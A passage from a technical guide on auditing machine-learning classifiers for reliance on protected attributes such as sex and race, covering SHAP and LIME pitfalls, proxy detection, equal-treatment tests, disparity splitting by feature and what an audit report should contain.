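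### Low ranks for attributes that the model does receive

Another random forest trained on the Adult data kept sex as one of its 14 features and ranked it ninth. Grau, Nápoles and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Implicit Bias Using SHAP Feature Importance and Fuzzy Cognitive Maps*, compared each feature's SHAP importance with its association with sex, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect):

| Rank | Feature | Importance | Association with sex |
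|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Marital status | 0.066 | 0.46 |
| 2 | Relationship | 0.055 | 0.65 |
| 3 | Capital gain | 0.046 | 0.03 |
| 4 | Occupation | 0.040 | 0.42 |
| 9 | Sex | 0.014 | |
| 13 | Race | 0.004 | 0.12 |

Marital status, relationship and occupation together account for 41% of the total importance, compared with 4% for sex. Grau and colleagues conclude that a low SHAP importance doesn't rule out bias. The associations show only that these features could serve as proxies. The removal experiment is better evidence that forests trained on these data use them as proxies, since most of the gap remained.

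Comparing features with the attribute one at a time can also miss proxies. Native country had an association of 0.41 with race but ranked last, and no other feature's association with race exceeded 0.12. In the forest that Papanikou and colleagues trained on the same dataset, the rate of positive predictions was 0.099 higher for White people than for Black people, and removing race left the gap at 0.102. An auditor who looked only at the ranking and the individual associations might conclude that neither race nor any proxy for it mattered much. Many weak associations can add up, which is a good reason to measure proxies by predicting the attribute from all the other features at once, as Ceccon and colleagues do.

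Grau and colleagues tried to measure the hidden influence with a network that links features according to their associations. It starts from one person's SHAP values and passes them along the links over several rounds. For one person in the Adult data, the value for sex rose from almost zero to 0.3, while race reached only 0.14. The rise is weaker evidence than it seems, because the method rescales the values in every round so that their squares add up to 1. With 14 features and the setting used here, a typical feature ends up near $0.8/\sqrt{14} \approx 0.21$ whatever the model does. The difference between sex and race is more informative, but the links come from the data, not the model, so the network can't show whether the forest uses an association.

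Absolute averages can also make an attribute seem harmless when an auditor compares groups. Papanikou and colleagues used LIME, a method that fits a simple model around each prediction, and averaged its attributions separately for men and women in the Adult data. By absolute average, sex was almost equally important for both groups, but the signed averages showed that sex mostly pushed women towards the unfavourable prediction.

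### When a zero does rule out a gap

If a model is linear and its features are independent, a zero attribution for the protected attribute does guarantee demographic parity. Mougan, State and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Demographic Parity*, proved that under these conditions the attribution is zero for everyone exactly when the model's output is independent of the attribute. (This is the exact test that *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, a doctoral thesis that includes the paper, also presents.)

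This follows from the formula for the attribution, $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$. If the attribute takes at least two values in the data, the attribution can be zero for everyone only if $\beta_i = 0$. The output then depends only on the other features, none of which carries any information about the attribute. If $\beta_i$ isn't zero, the attribute changes the output and no other feature can offset that change.

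The result fails when features are dependent, even for a linear model. In the counterexample by Mougan and colleagues, $X_1$ takes the values −2, −1, 1 and 2 equally often, and the protected attribute is its square, $A = X_1^2$, which is either 1 or 4. Let the model be $f = X_1$. The interventional attribution for $A$ is zero because the model doesn't use it. The conditional attribution is also zero, because it is half the average of $X_1$ among people with the same $A$, and that average is zero in both groups.

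The two groups also have the same average score, but their scores are spread differently. If the classifier approves everyone with a score above 1.5, it approves half of the group with $A=4$ and nobody with $A=1$. An auditor who looked for proxies by comparing interventional and conditional importance would find nothing if they explained the score. If they explained the decision instead, the conditional attribution for $A$ would be +0.125 in the group with $A=4$ and −0.125 in the group with $A=1$, while the interventional attribution would still be zero.

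### Predicting the group from the attributions

Mougan and colleagues therefore examine the attributions of all the other features. They say a model satisfies "equal treatment" if the joint distribution of its attributions is the same in every group. Because the attributions sum to the output minus the baseline, equal treatment implies demographic parity.

Demographic parity doesn't imply equal treatment, because differences in the attributions can cancel. In one of their examples, the score is the sum of two features. The first feature averages 2 and the second −2 in one group, and these averages are swapped in the other. The scores have the same distribution in both groups. But with the whole population as the background, the first feature raises the score by 2 on average in one group and lowers it by 2 in the other.

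To test for equal treatment, they train a second classifier, the inspector, to guess people's group from their attributions:

1. Train the model on one third of the data.
2. Compute attributions for the second third and train the inspector on them, leaving out the attribution of the protected attribute itself.
3. Use the last third to calculate the inspector's AUC, the probability that it gives a random member of the group a higher score than a random non-member. If equal treatment holds, the AUC is 0.5 for any inspector.
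4. Check whether the AUC is significantly above 0.5, using the Brunner–Munzel test.

The test requires people's group membership but not their true outcomes, and the AUC doesn't depend on the relative sizes of the groups.

Mougan and colleagues applied it to XGBoost models trained on Californian census data, with logistic regression as the inspector. For comparison, they trained another inspector on the predictions alone, which tests for demographic parity:

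| Task | Groups | AUC from attributions | AUC from predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Asian and Other | 0.794 | 0.709 |
| Income | White and Black | 0.613 | 0.570 |
| Income | Black and Mixed | 0.603 | 0.523 |
| Employment | Other and Black | 0.744 | 0.524 |
| Travel time to work | Asian and Black | 0.677 | 0.502 |
| Change of address | Asian and Mixed | 0.753 | 0.511 |

When people were assigned to groups at random, the AUC for predicting their group from the attributions was 0.501. In the last three rows, the group can be inferred from the attributions but hardly from the predictions.

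A high AUC can accompany a small effect. The attributions give an AUC of 0.80 for both $f = Z$ and $f = 0.01Z$, although the gap between the groups' average scores is only 0.006 for the second model. In a linear model, each interventional attribution is the feature shifted and multiplied by a constant, so the inspector can learn as much from the attributions as from the features that the model uses. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* goes too far in arguing that an inspector that beats chance proves the model treats groups differently, because $f = Z$ applies the same formula to everyone. The inspector detects that the model uses features related to group membership, which may be unjustified proxies or legitimate qualifications.

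Predicting the protected group from the model's attributions is still more useful than checking whether the data contain proxies. Mougan and colleagues simulated a model that had access to a feature correlated with the group but learned to predict an outcome unrelated to that feature. The AUC from attributions stayed near 0.5, while an inspector trained on the raw features gave a false positive. The method can therefore help distinguish proxies the model uses from those that are merely available.

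A weak inspector can miss unequal treatment. On the income data, decision-tree inspectors reached AUCs of only 0.63 to 0.66, compared with 0.77 to 0.82 for logistic regression. But logistic regression can fail completely. In another example from the paper, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are two fair coin tosses, coded 0 and 1, and the model is $f = X_1 - X_2$. People belong to the protected group if their tosses match. Everyone in the group scores 0, and everyone else scores −1 or 1. With a cutoff of 0.5, the classifier approves nobody in the group and half of everyone else. Yet no weighted sum of the two attributions separates the groups, so a logistic inspector has an AUC of exactly 0.5. An auditor should also try an inspector that can learn interactions.

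### Zero attributions that hide reliance

An attribute that a model ignores always has an interventional SHAP value of zero, but an attribute that the model uses can also have a value of zero. Bhattacharjee and colleagues constructed a function of two features for data that lie on a ring. The SHAP value of the first feature is zero at every point on the ring, even though the function varies with that feature there.

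The same thing can happen in a much smaller example. Let a model use a person's ethnic group and district. Groups 1 and 2 each make up a quarter of the population and live only in the north. Group 3 makes up the other half and lives only in the south. The model gives these scores:

| Group | Score in the north | Score in the south |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 (no such people) |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 (no such people) |
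| 3 | 0.5 (no such people) | 0.5 |

Members of groups 1 and 2 live in the same district, so the difference between their scores, 0.6 and 0.4, is due entirely to their group.

For a member of group 1, the interventional attribution calculation starts from the real population's average score of 0.5. If her group is revealed first, the expected score becomes the average of 0.6 and 0.2, which is 0.4, a change of −0.1. If her district is revealed first, the expected score is 0.5, and adding her group raises it to 0.6, a change of +0.1. The attribution for her group is the mean of the two changes, which is zero. For group 2 the signs are reversed, and for group 3 both changes are zero.

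Ethnic group therefore has an importance of exactly zero and ranks last. All the credit goes to the district, with +0.1 for members of group 1 and −0.1 for members of group 2, even though they live in the same place.

This happens because KernelSHAP builds hybrid rows that place members of group 1 in the south, where none exist, and the low score there cancels the advantage that real members have in the north. Bhattacharjee and colleagues deliberately chose the values outside their ring, using a linear program. They point out that other researchers have exploited the same weakness to make an unfair algorithm look fair. In an ordinary trained model, an exact cancellation would be a coincidence, but a partial one could still lower an attribute's rank.

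### Shuffling the columns

As a simple remedy, Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose shuffling each column of the data independently before running KernelSHAP, then using the shuffled table both as the background and as the set of people to explain. The shuffled rows contain all combinations of values, including those that never occur in reality.

In the example, this brings in members of groups 1 and 2 who live in the south. Their attributions for ethnic group are −0.2 and +0.2, and each of these combinations makes up an eighth of the shuffled rows. The importance of ethnic group rises from 0 to 0.05, the same as the district's.

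They proved that if a feature's SHAP value is zero for every combination of values, the model's output can be computed without that feature. For small but non-zero importances, they proved a bound. Let the model's output lie between 0 and 1, and let a feature have importance $\epsilon$ on the shuffled distribution. Then there is a function $g$ that doesn't use the feature and satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f(X) - g(X))^2\bigr] < d^2\epsilon,$$

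where $d$ is the number of features and the average is over the shuffled distribution. For importances estimated with KernelSHAP, the bound is $d^2(\epsilon + \eta)$. The extra term $\eta$ is the error relative to the result that KernelSHAP would approach with unlimited data. The theorem doesn't require KernelSHAP to approximate the exact Shapley values well.

For a typical audit, the bound is too loose to be much use. With 12 features and an importance of 0.01, it is $144 \times 0.01 = 1.44$. But the constant function $g = 0.5$ has a mean squared difference of at most 0.25 from any model with outputs between 0 and 1. The bound therefore adds information only if the importance is below about 0.0017. To guarantee a root-mean-square difference of at most 0.1, the importance would have to be below 0.00007, and sampling noise can easily produce a larger value than that. The exact size of $\eta$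 is also unknown, although Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite evidence that it is small in practice.

The theorem also assumes a plain regression, so an analyst who wants to use it should switch off the SHAP library's default feature selection.

Another limitation is that the average is taken over shuffled rows, some of which describe people who don't exist. In the example, half of the shuffled rows describe real people, so the mean squared difference for real people can be at most twice the average. If many features depend strongly on each other, real people may make up a tiny share of the shuffled rows, and the model could depend heavily on the attribute for them while the average stays small. Shuffling can also overstate the attribute's importance. If a model uses sex only for women recorded as husbands, sex would have some importance after shuffling, although this affects hardly anyone.

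Bhattacharjee and colleagues wanted to establish when a common practice is justified. They don't recommend their procedure as the first choice for discarding features, because better methods exist. Even a perfect guarantee would cover only the classifier's reliance on the attribute, not the gap between groups.

### The impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) gives a more general result about the attribution for a single person. It covers methods that are complete (another word for efficient) and linear, including SHAP. Linear means that if a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

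Suppose that an auditor uses a person's attribution to decide whether the model responds to small changes in a feature. The sensitivity of this test is the lowest probability with which it flags a model that responds. The specificity is the lowest probability with which it clears a model that doesn't. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity},$$

which is no better than guessing. A test that flags every responsive model with a probability of at least 90% also flags some unresponsive model with a probability of at least 90%.

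A model with a single feature is enough to understand why. Let age be spread evenly between 20 and 60, and explain the score of a 40-year-old. Completeness forces the attribution to equal her score minus the average score, and the average depends on ages far from 40:

| Model | Score at 40 | Average score | Attribution for age | Effect of one more year at 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily from 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | +0.0125 |
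| Flat at 0.5 from 35 to 45, lower elsewhere | 0.5 | 0.3 | +0.2 | 0 |

The attribution is zero for the model that responds to a small change in age and positive for the one that doesn't. More generally, the proof shows that adjusting a model elsewhere can produce any attribution, whatever the model does near the person.

The theorem assumes that the feature varies continuously around the person's value and that the background includes values outside that neighbourhood. Bilodeau and colleagues expect the result to extend to discrete features with more than a few values, so it applies to age but not directly to sex recorded as 0 or 1. A zero can still mislead for binary inputs, as the small example by Létoffé and colleagues showed. The theorem also assumes that the set of possible models is flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the person with a piecewise linear function elsewhere.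 Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition, but linear models don't.

The theorem is also a worst-case result about one person, so it doesn't apply to a rank based on many people. In the first model in the table, age has an average importance of 0.125 across all ages, so the reliance is no longer hidden. The ring example is more worrying for an auditor who uses ranks, because averaging over all the data doesn't help there.

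Bilodeau and colleagues have some evidence that the problem goes beyond the worst case. For a simple family of one-feature models with random coefficients, they proved that the sign of the attribution doesn't match the direction of the local effect at least a quarter of the time. They also trained neural networks on eight tabular and image datasets. To test whether a network responded to a feature, they moved the feature up and down by as much as 10% of its range and recorded the outputs. SHAP was close to random guessing at identifying the features that mattered. On simple tabular data, LIME and gradient-based methods sometimes did better. The experiments left out categorical features, so they didn't test attributes such as sex and race.

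They advise defining the question precisely, then querying the model many times while changing the feature of interest directly. For a protected attribute with two recorded values, this takes just one extra query per person.

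## Confirming the diagnosis and reporting it

The most direct way to confirm that a model relies on a protected attribute is to change each person's recorded value, leave the other inputs alone and query the model again. This requires no background data, coalitions or Shapley values. If the model relies on the attribute, an auditor still has to find out whether this affects accuracy or fairness, and whether proxies contribute to the gap between groups.

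### Changing only the recorded value

An auditor should note how many decisions change, in which direction, and how far the scores move. Take the score $f = Z - 0.6A$ from the discussion of high ranks. Half of the people belong to group $A=1$, and the proxy $Z$ equals 1 for 80% of them and 20% of everyone else. Changing $A$ moves every score by 0.6, but the effect on decisions depends on the cutoff:

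| Cutoff | Decisions that change | Approval rate, members | Approval rate, others | Members, if everyone has the entry $A=0$ | Others, if everyone has the entry $A=0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0% | 80% | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% | 20% | 80% | 20% |

The score relies on the attribute. With a cutoff of 0.3, no decisions change when the attribute does, but with a cutoff of 0.5, half of them do.

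The last two columns measure the effect on fairness. The auditor gives everyone the same value for the protected attribute, then compares the true groups again. With the higher cutoff, members' approval rate is 20 percentage points lower than non-members', but it would be 60 points higher if everyone had the same value. The same procedure works for the average odds difference. If the attribute interacts with other features, the result may depend on which value everyone gets, so the auditor should try each one.

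This test can also detect reliance that KernelSHAP misses. In the example with three ethnic groups and two districts, the attribution for ethnic group was zero for everyone, yet changing a northerner's ethnic group from 1 to 2 lowers the score from 0.6 to 0.4.

Some of the changed rows describe implausible people, as do some of KernelSHAP's hybrid rows. An auditor can check whether the result holds among people for whom either value is plausible, such as those who have never married. The test also can't detect proxies. If $f = Z$, for example, changing $A$ changes no one's prediction.

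### Shuffling the attribute

Shuffling the attribute's column gives each person the entry of someone chosen at random. If a share $p$ of the entries are 1, a person's entry changes with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is 50% for two equal groups but only 9.5% when members are 5% of the population. In an additive model with coefficient $b$, the average absolute change in the output is therefore

$$2p(1-p)\,|b| .$$

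This is the formula for mean absolute importance, so for such a model the average change after shuffling doesn't independently confirm a KernelSHAP result. It also understates reliance for small groups in the same way. Changing everyone's entry instead gives $|b|$ whatever the group's size.

Shuffling is more useful for measuring fairness and accuracy. It breaks the link between the attribute's entries and the true groups, so any gap that remains must come through other features. For $f = Z - 0.6A$, the gap between the average scores rises from 0 to 0.6, which shows that the attribute was offsetting the proxy. For $f = Z$, the gap stays at 0.6. Each shuffle is random, so the auditor should average the results over several shuffles.

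This test requires no retraining, so it would be an easy way to examine the four classifiers in the 14-classifier study that performed poorly and ranked sex highly. If giving everyone the same value for recorded sex, or shuffling the values, left their accuracy and fairness as poor as before, the weight on recorded sex would not be the direct cause. It could still have done harm during training by distorting the weights on other features.

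### Retraining without the attribute

Retraining, unlike shuffling, shows what the training method would produce without the attribute. Suppose that the labels follow $Z - 0.6A$ exactly and a developer fits a linear regression on $Z$ alone. On average, $A$ is 0.6 higher when $Z = 1$ than when $Z = 0$, so the regression gives $Z$ a coefficient of $1 - 0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.64$. The gap between the groups' average scores becomes $0.64 \times 0.6 = 0.384$, compared with 0 in the original model and 0.6 after shuffling $A$. The gap is smaller after retraining than after shuffling because retraining reduces the weight on the proxy, $Z$, from 1 to 0.64.

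An auditor should compare the two models' accuracy, disparity and attributions for the other features. Both explanations should use the same people and background rows, and training each version with several seeds helps separate the effect of the attribute from chance. If the disparity shrinks and accuracy doesn't fall, the developer can probably do without the attribute. A larger disparity, like the one Datta, Sen and Zick found for a decision tree, suggests that the attribute had been reducing it. If the disparity hardly changes and the attributions of related features rise, as in the census removal study, the model is relying on proxies instead. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) calls this shift "correlation laundering".

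In *Explainability for Fair Machine Learning*, Begley, Schwedes and colleagues (2020) made an income network ignore the sex column without deleting it. They trained the network further on the Adult data, using the same kind of penalty as Frye and colleagues, and nearly all its predictions stayed the same. The gap between men and women fell only from 0.193 to 0.184, while marital status and relationship contributed more to the gap than before.

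Sex may have contributed much more than 0.009 to the original gap, because the proxies could have replaced its contribution during the extra training. Retraining tests whether a model can produce the gap without the attribute, so measuring what the attribute does in the model under review requires changing or shuffling its entries.

### Splitting a disparity by feature

KernelSHAP attributions can help locate the rest of the gap, provided that the analyst keeps their signs. For each person $i$, the attributions and the baseline sum to the output:

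$$f(x_i) = v(\varnothing) + \sum_j \phi_{ij} .$$

Now average both sides over the members of a group, do the same for everyone else, and subtract. The baseline is the same for both groups, so it cancels:

$$\bar f_1 - \bar f_0 = \sum_j D_j, \qquad D_j = \bar\phi_{1j} - \bar\phi_{0j} .$$

Here $\bar f_1$ and $\bar\phi_{1j}$ are the averages for members, and $\bar f_0$ and $\bar\phi_{0j}$ those for the others. The difference $D_j$ is feature $j$'s contribution to the gap between the groups' average outputs. For the two models above, the contributions are:

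| Model | Average attribution for $Z$: members, others | $D_Z$ | Average attribution for $A$: members, others | $D_A$ | Total gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $Z - 0.6A$ | +0.3, −0.3 | +0.6 | −0.3, +0.3 | −0.6 | 0 |
| $Z$ | +0.3, −0.3 | +0.6 | 0, 0 | 0 | +0.6 |

In the first model, the split reveals the offsetting that mean absolute importance hides.

The split in the table uses interventional values. Conditional values for $f = Z$ would also add up to 0.6, but each feature would get 0.3, even though the model ignores $A$. The choice of background matters less for this split than for the rank. In an additive model, a different background shifts everyone's attribution for a feature by the same amount, so $D_j$ doesn't change, but it can change if the model has interactions.

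### Biases that offset each other

Scott Lundberg tried this method on a simulated lender in 2020, in SHAP's *Explaining quantitative measures of fairness*. The simulation had 10,000 people, about half of them women, whose true risk of default was unrelated to sex. An XGBoost model predicted default from job history, reported income, credit inquiries and late payments. Lundberg then introduced errors into the data and split the gap in predicted log-odds:

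| Error in the data | Predicted risk for women compared with men | Features responsible in the split |
|---|---|---|
| None | About the same | None |
| Women's reported income is too low | Higher | Reported income |
| Women's late payments are under-reported | Lower | Late payments |
| Women's defaults are under-reported | About the same | None |
| Same, but the model also gets a purchase score correlated with sex | Lower | Purchase score |
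| Same, and women's job history is under-reported | About the same | Purchase score and job history, in opposite directions |

The missing defaults had no effect until the model had a feature that correlated with sex. In the last row, the model would pass a test of demographic parity, but some individuals would still be harmed. For example, women who had never shopped at the brand would get worse credit scores than they deserved.

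Lundberg then added sex to the model's inputs. The purchase score's contribution moved to sex, while job history's stayed where it was. In the simulation, this distinguished errors in the labels from errors in a feature. Real data may not support the same conclusion, because sex might also take over a contribution if the true outcomes differed between women and men for reasons that the other features don't capture. Lundberg similarly notes that, for income, the split looks the same whether women earn less or the data under-report what they earn.

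The results are also cleaner than usual because each tree in the model had only one split. Such a model is additive in log-odds, so there were no interactions to divide among the features.

Begley and colleagues developed an equivalent split in the same year. They divide each person's output by the share of people in that person's group, give the two groups opposite signs, and average the resulting attributions over everyone. The group shares cancel, leaving the difference between the group averages. They applied the split to predicted probabilities, so the gap in final decisions may differ from the 0.193 they found.

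They also found offsetting in a model trained on real data. They added a correction to their income network and trained it until the combined model came close to demographic parity. In the combined model, sex and relationship almost perfectly offset the contributions of marital status and other features.

*Explanation-Aware Fairness Beyond Output Parity* (2026), a study of medical image classifiers, proposes measuring how much of the difference in attributions disappears when they are summed. One simple version of such a ratio is

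$$1 - \frac{\left|\sum_j D_j\right|}{\sum_j |D_j|} .$$

The study's ratio equals 1 for $Z - 0.6A$ and 0 for $Z$. The study rightly recommends it as a diagnostic and not as a measure of fairness, because the model with a ratio of 0 here is the one with the gap of 0.6.

### What the split leaves out

*On Explaining Unfairness* (2024) notes that dividing the gap among features ignores how the features influence one another. If sex affects occupation and occupation affects income, this division may assign the gap to income alone. The overview also describes an alternative that divides the gap among causal paths from the attribute to the outcome, but it requires a causal model of the features.

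Ghosh, Basu and Meel (2022), in *How Biased are Your Features?*, object that the SHAP-based splits give no separate figure for joint effects. They illustrate their own variance-based method with a decision tree that approves people for health insurance using fitness and income. The tree approved 69.5% of young people and 16.5% of elderly people, a gap of 0.53. Their method assigned 0.355 to fitness, 0.098 to income and 0.055 to their joint effect.

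They then lowered the income threshold for less fit people from 0.69 to 0.55. This helped elderly applicants, who tended to be less fit but richer, and the gap fell to 0.001. Fitness still contributed +0.322, but income now contributed −0.388, with a joint effect of +0.07.

The objection about joint effects is fair, because the Shapley value divides them among the features involved. Ghosh, Basu and Meel also argue that averaging local explanations approximates the gap poorly. But exact Shapley values for the decision must add up to the gap in decisions, so any mismatch must come from estimation error or from explaining a different output, such as the probability. The contributions Ghosh, Basu and Meel compute add up to about 0.51 for the first tree, slightly short of 0.53.

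### Splitting gaps in error rates

To split a gap in error rates, the analyst explains the final decisions and compares only people with the same true label. Let $D_j^{(0)}$ be feature $j$'s contribution among people whose true label is negative, and $D_j^{(1)}$ its contribution among those whose true label is positive. The first set of contributions adds up to the gap in false positive rates and the second to the gap in true positive rates. The average odds difference is therefore

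$$\sum_j \frac{D_j^{(0)} + D_j^{(1)}}{2} .$$

The employment classifier from the start had an average odds difference of −0.05. Suppose that it used only sex and schooling, and that the contributions were as follows:

| Feature | Gap in false positive rates | Gap in true positive rates | Average odds difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | −0.04 | −0.14 | −0.09 |
| Schooling | +0.14 | −0.06 | +0.04 |
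| Total | +0.10 | −0.20 | −0.05 |

Sex lowers women's rate of positive predictions whether or not they have a job. Schooling partly hides this by raising the rate for jobless women.

Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard (2026), in *Shapley meets Rawls*, split a gap in true positive rates among the features and tested whether each contribution was statistically significant. They combined five classifiers to predict income on the Adult data from age, education, weekly hours and marital status. The true positive rate was 0.24 higher for men than for women. (They report 0.482 because they divide the rates by 0.5, the rate of a random classifier.) Without that division, age contributed about 0.22, hours 0.14, education 0.03 and marital status −0.15. Every contribution except education's was significant.

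The negative sign for marital status is surprising, since other studies of these data found that it favoured men. The difference may come from looking only at high earners, from using just four features, or from the way Amri-Jouidel and colleagues handle absent features, which they drop instead of filling in from background rows. The result also depended on the rule for dividing the credit, as the contribution of marital status was close to zero under the solidarity value, an alternative to the Shapley value. An auditor should therefore check a surprising contribution by changing or shuffling the feature before acting on it.

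It also helps to look at each group separately before choosing a remedy. Age raised the true positive rate for men and had almost no effect on it for women. Reducing the influence of age might therefore narrow the gap by making predictions worse for men without improving them for women.

### Importance scores for fairness

Another approach is to measure how a fairness metric changes when a feature is missing. *Fair Feature Importance Scores via Feature Occlusion and Permutation* defines the occlusion score of feature $j$ as

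$$\rho_j = h(\text{model trained without } j) - h(\text{model trained with } j),$$

where $h$ is a measure of bias. A negative score means that the bias is smaller without the feature. The permutation score is similar, except that the developer shuffles the feature and then retrains the model. In a simulation with ten features, two of which were correlated with the protected attribute, both scores were strongly negative for those two.

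Training a new model for every feature takes time, so the occlusion method can use many small models instead. For the Adult data, which had 96 columns after encoding, Little and colleagues trained 2,000 random forests, each on a random 20% of the rows and 20% of the columns. They compared the average bias of the forests that lacked a column with the average over all forests. The column for husbands had the most negative score. Weekly hours increased the bias but also improved accuracy. In the German Credit data, the duration and size of the loan helped with prediction without harming fairness.

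Because of the shortcut, the score describes small models trained on random subsets of the features, not the deployed model. Each forest was trained on only about 19 columns, so a forest without a given column usually lacked that column's proxies too. The size of the score can also mislead at first. Since 80% of the forests lack any given column, the score is only a fifth of the difference between forests without the column and forests with it.

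When the developer retrains a full model, correlated features create the opposite problem. If two columns carry the same information about sex, removing either one alone may change nothing, so both would score near zero. Removing or shuffling them together solves this.

### Differences between subgroups

Comparing women with men can miss a problem that affects only some women or some men. In *Feature Importance Disparities for Data Bias Investigations*, Chang, Fishman and Neel (2024) search for subgroups, defined by combinations of protected attributes, in which a feature's importance (its average attribution) differs most from its importance in the whole dataset. There are too many combinations to check one by one, so they use an optimisation algorithm. In about half of their tests, the subgroups found this way showed larger differences on new data than any subgroup defined by a single protected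 attribute.

In the COMPAS data on reoffending, the number of prior offences was much more important for a subgroup made up largely of Native American and African American men, about 9% of the training data. The random forest's accuracy was only about 1% lower for this subgroup than overall, and its false positive rate about 1% higher. Training a separate model for the subgroup raised its accuracy by 7% and reduced the false positive rate by 7.5%. Removing the number of prior offences from the original model also narrowed the disparity somewhat, but noticeably reduced performance.

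A difference in importance doesn't guarantee a disparity in outcomes, as Chang and colleagues acknowledge. Because the algorithm selects extreme cases, an auditor should confirm them on data the algorithm hasn't used. A separate model for a racial subgroup relies directly on race, which may be unlawful even if the model makes fewer errors.

### Finding proxies one at a time

If a disparity remains without the attribute, the next step is to look for features that reveal it. Correlations and similar averages can miss a feature that reveals group membership for only a few people. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, therefore tests a feature's most revealing value or range. Sharma, who works at the lending company Upstart, divides the feature's values into regions, such as tenths of the data, and calculates the share of group members in each. The feature counts as a proxy if the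 largest share reaches

$$T = \frac{B\pi}{1 - \pi + B\pi},$$

where $\pi$ is the group's share of the population and $B$ is the strength of evidence that the organisation requires. With $B = 19$, the threshold is 95% for a group that makes up half of the population and 37% for one that makes up 3%. A fixed threshold of 95% would require far stronger evidence for the smaller group.

Sharma simulated 10,000 people, 20% of them group members, and set the strength of the association at 19 for three kinds of feature:

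| Feature | Largest share of members in any region | AUC for predicting membership | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership rises steadily with the feature | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.204 |
| Members concentrated in one range | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.098 |
| Revealing value that only 1% of people have | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.009 |

An auditor who relied on the AUC would find the first proxy and miss the other two. But on average, all three shares were slightly below the threshold of 0.826, so the new test would often have missed the proxies too.

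In the Adult data, the test flagged "husband" as a proxy for men and "wife" as a proxy for women. It also flagged China, India and Vietnam as countries of origin that reveal Asian or Pacific Islander race. Mutual information was higher for the United States than for any of these countries, because many more people in the data come from there.

The test can also miss a proxy with a large effect. A weak proxy that affects everyone can create a larger disparity than a strong one that affects 1% of people. In the running example, 80% of people with $Z = 1$ are members, so the test misses $Z$ at $B = 19$, where the threshold is 95%. Yet $Z$ produces the entire gap of 0.6 in the model $f = Z$. The test would flag $Z$ if the organisation chose $B = 3$, which lowers the threshold to 75%.

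### Finding combinations of proxies

An auditor can use the classifier proposed by Ceccon and colleagues, or the equal-treatment test by Mougan and colleagues, to detect features that reveal the attribute only when combined.

In *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, Sonna and Grastien (2025) find a minimal combination of a person's features that guarantees the decision they received, then check whether everyone who could really have those features belongs to the same protected group. In their German Credit example, a man got a favourable decision, and the combination that guaranteed it included being single and borrowing for a car. The data contained no single women who borrowed for a car, so the combination applied only to men, although it didn't include gender.

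The method depends on rules that hold without exception, so it would miss a combination that applies to men 95% of the time. The rule in this example holds only because the dataset is limited, since single women do buy cars on credit. A decision can also have several minimal sets. Sonna and Grastien define it as biased only if every one of them involves the attribute or reveals it, so an auditor who finds one such set still has to check the others.

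Developers can also look for proxies before training a model. *A preprocessing Shapley value-based approach to detect relevant and disparity prone features* (Pelegrina, Couceiro and Duarte, 2024) measures how strongly each coalition of features is associated with the label. If two features' joint association with the label is weaker than the sum of their separate associations, they are at least partly redundant, and one may be a proxy for the other. This method has the same weakness as SHAP's redundancy measure, because both consider only information about the label.

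These searches find features that could serve as proxies, except for the equal-treatment test, which examines the model's attributions. An auditor can check whether the model uses the features found by shuffling them together, without retraining, and measuring the gap again. Shuffling $Z$ in the model $f = Z$ removes the whole gap. In a real model, accuracy may fall too, and someone then has to judge whether the feature is a legitimate qualification, which shuffling cannot determine.

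### From the pattern to the next test

The rank and the disparity together suggest which tests to run next. "High" and "low" should refer to the size of the attribute's importance as well as its position:

| Rank | Disparity | Possible readings | Next tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Yes | The attribute widens the gap, narrows a gap that proxies create, or has little effect on it | Split the gap by feature; give everyone the same entry and measure the gap again; retrain without the attribute |
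| High | No | The attribute offsets proxies; the model's outputs hardly vary; or opposite gaps cancel in the metric | Check the signs and sizes of the attributions; report true and false positive rates separately; check whether the law allows this use |
| Low | Yes | The model uses proxies; the group is small; or unrealistic rows hide the reliance | Change the entries; calculate importance within each group; search for proxies and shuffle them together |
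| Low | No | The model may neither rely on the attribute nor treat the groups differently on this metric | Change the entries anyway; try other metrics and subgroups; check that the sample is large enough to detect a gap |

Whoever controls the model or the explanation data can make a protected attribute look unimportant, so an auditor should run the explanation.

### What to report

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use feature attributions. It covers the explained output, the definition of the features, the background data, the value function, the sampling and the known weaknesses of the method. They also warn against reading an attribution as the effect of changing a feature. In the model $Z - 0.6A$, for instance, a member's attribution for $A$ is −0.3, but changing her $A$ from 1 to 0 would raise her score by 0.6.

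For an audit of a protected attribute, the report should state:

- which model the auditor examined, and whether the conclusion concerns that model or the method that produced it;
- whether the explanation covers the score, the log-odds or the final decision, including any correction by group;
- how the developer coded the attribute, which columns the analyst grouped, and how many features the ranking contains;
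- how many people and background rows the analyst used, how the analyst chose them, and each group's share of both;
- the value function, the number of coalitions, the software version, the random seeds and any feature selection;
- the attribute's importance and rank, with an interval for the rank, and its average signed attribution in each group;
- each group's selection rate, true positive rate and false positive rate, with the number of people behind each one;
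- what happened to predictions, accuracy and disparity when the auditor changed the entries, shuffled them and retrained the model without the attribute;
- which proxies the auditor looked for, with what method and threshold, and whether the model used them;
- who ran the explanation, and who supplied the model and the data.
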